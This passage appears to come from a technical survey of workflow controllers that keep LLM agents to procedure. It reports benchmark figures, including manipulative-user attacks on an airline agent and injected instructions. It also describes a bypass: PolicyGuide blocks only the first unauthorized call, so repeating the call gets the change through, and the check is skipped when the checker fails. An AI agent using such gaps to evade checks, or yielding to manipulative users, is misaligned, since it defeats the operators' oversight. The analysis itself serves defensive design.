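PolicyGuide saves the agent's position in a workflow for each of the user's open requests. A second model starts from that position to identify the next unmet step. Ordinary code then saves the new position, or rejects it if it isn't in the workflow.

With the ordinary simulated users of τ²-bench, PolicyGuide's benefit depended on how much the order of steps mattered. In telecom, where about 54% of the policy requirements depend on order, it produced the large gain described in the previous section. Only 4.7% of the airline requirements and 3.6% of the retail requirements depend on order. With PolicyGuide, the share of airline tasks that GPT 5.4 solved in all four attempts rose from 46.0% to 62.0%, but a simpler check on each proposed change achieved 58.0%, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The retail gain, from 59.6% to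 61.4%, could also be due to chance.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether telecom agents that reached a correct result had followed the procedure. Among runs that passed the benchmark's own test, 35.4% completed every required step in order without PolicyGuide and 63.4% did with it, so more than a third still skipped or misordered a step even with the guide.

The evaluation used CRAFT to test how agents handle manipulative users, who invent reasons why they qualify for a change that the airline's policy forbids. There were 20 attack tasks with four attempts each.

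| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No help | 20.0% |
| Check on each proposed change | 12.5% |
| PolicyGuide | 8.7% |

These rates correspond to about 16, 10 and 7 successes in 80 attempts. Kang and colleagues conclude that PolicyGuide is robust to these attacks because it prevented 91.3% of them, but the agent already resisted 80% without either safeguard. The gap between the two safeguards is also weak evidence that PolicyGuide is better, because there were so few tasks.

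PolicyGuide blocks only the first unauthorized change after each user message. It tells the agent what is missing, then stops blocking until the user writes again, so an agent can get the change through by immediately repeating the call. If the second model fails to respond, the run continues without its check. Kang and colleagues chose these settings to keep conversations moving. A developer who relies on stage order for security should block every repeated unauthorized call and stop the run when the check fails.

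Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if the checker runs before every action that could be the first violation. A check on tool calls comes too late if the first violation is a message, such as one telling the participants' assistant that the manager has approved the move. PolicyGuide doesn't meet this condition, because it runs mainly after user messages and the agent can take several actions before the next message.

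*SDOF* (Wang, 2026) runs a skill only if the workflow's current stage permits it. A trained model first classifies what the user wants, and a dispatcher then checks the matching skill against the current stage. The dispatcher also checks conditions before and after the skill runs. SDOF completed 86.5% of its tasks and blocked all 22 operations in a subset of injected instructions and illegal requests.

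A perfect score on 22 cases is encouraging, but if the cases were independent and typical, a controller with a true failure rate of about 13% would still achieve it 5% of the time. Wang also counted 201 stage-order conflicts in 960 dialogues, or about one for every five dialogues. A conflict needn't be an attack, since an honest user may ask for something too early. If those dialogues are typical, the controller will need to handle honest users well at least as often as it needs to resist attacks.

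### The cost of a workflow graph

A workflow controller needs a defined set of stages and transitions between them. Shi and colleagues wrote FlowAgent's workflows by hand and list this as a limitation. UCAgent's developers arrived at 31 stages by repeatedly splitting the ones that failed. *MetaAgent* describes a system that builds the state machine automatically. Kang and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to generate PolicyGuide's workflows, but checked each one by hand against the policy and the tools.

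Users may also make legitimate requests outside the workflow. For example, a patient might pause a booking to ask about a medical condition and then want to resume. If a graph specified every move, the developer would have to add a path out and back at each point where this could happen. FlowAgent instead has a general action for answering outside questions, with no prerequisites. It enforces order only where an action depends on an earlier one.

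Using a model as the checker also adds cost and delay. PolicyGuide added $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation, and the simulated conversations took about five and a half times as long. A check in ordinary code, such as looking for a receipt, adds almost no cost or delay by comparison.

The simplest alternative is to put the whole procedure in the prompt. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) found in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* that this worked better than an outside program that tracks the stage and adds instructions on every turn. But when Kang and colleagues gave GPT 5.4 the workflow in its prompt, its retail score fell from 57.5% to 35.0%, while with PolicyGuide it rose to 72.5%.

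The two studies used different tasks and controllers, so a developer would have to test both approaches on the actual workflow. The comparison matters less for security, because a prompt can't block the model's actions.

### When the transition table is wrong

A controller enforces its table whether or not the table is right. For the meeting task, a developer might write:

```
NEEDS_INFO → READY
READY → POST_OBS
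POST_OBS → COMPLETED
```

This would block legitimate work. The agent couldn't return to NEEDS_INFO if a participant's address turned out to be missing after the move, and it couldn't leave COMPLETED if the user changed the time again.

In *AutoResearch*, Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026) report finding such a mistake in their own specification. Their program tracks whether the claims in a research paper still have valid evidence. A claim becomes "stale" when it loses its evidence, and the first table didn't let it leave that state. The table also prohibited a move from "supported" to "unsupported".

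Tests showed that ordinary operations led to these moves. For example, a researcher might attach new evidence that nobody had accepted yet to a stale claim, which should make the claim "unsupported". A researcher might also add a necessary premise that had not yet been accepted to a supported claim.

Kumar and colleagues changed the program to work out each claim's state from its evidence and reject any stored state that didn't match, rather than only adding the missing moves. A program that works out the meeting task's stage from its records wouldn't need a list of permitted moves either.

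After the correction, they ran 4,611 random operations. The program rejected 29, all as intended. Random tests like these are an easy way to find a table that is too strict. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, the tests show only that a program follows its own tables, which may still be wrong for the work.

A table that is too loose is harder to notice. In another test, Kumar and colleagues deleted some of the recorded links between evidence and claims in artificial examples. With 5% of the links missing, 17.2% of the statements that should have become invalid stayed acceptable. Adding false links had a similar effect, because a claim that had lost its real evidence could appear to have other support.

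The program did not warn about links that nobody had recorded. Similarly, if a developer forgot to list the notices as a condition for COMPLETED, the controller would accept the model's premature report and log it as a valid move.
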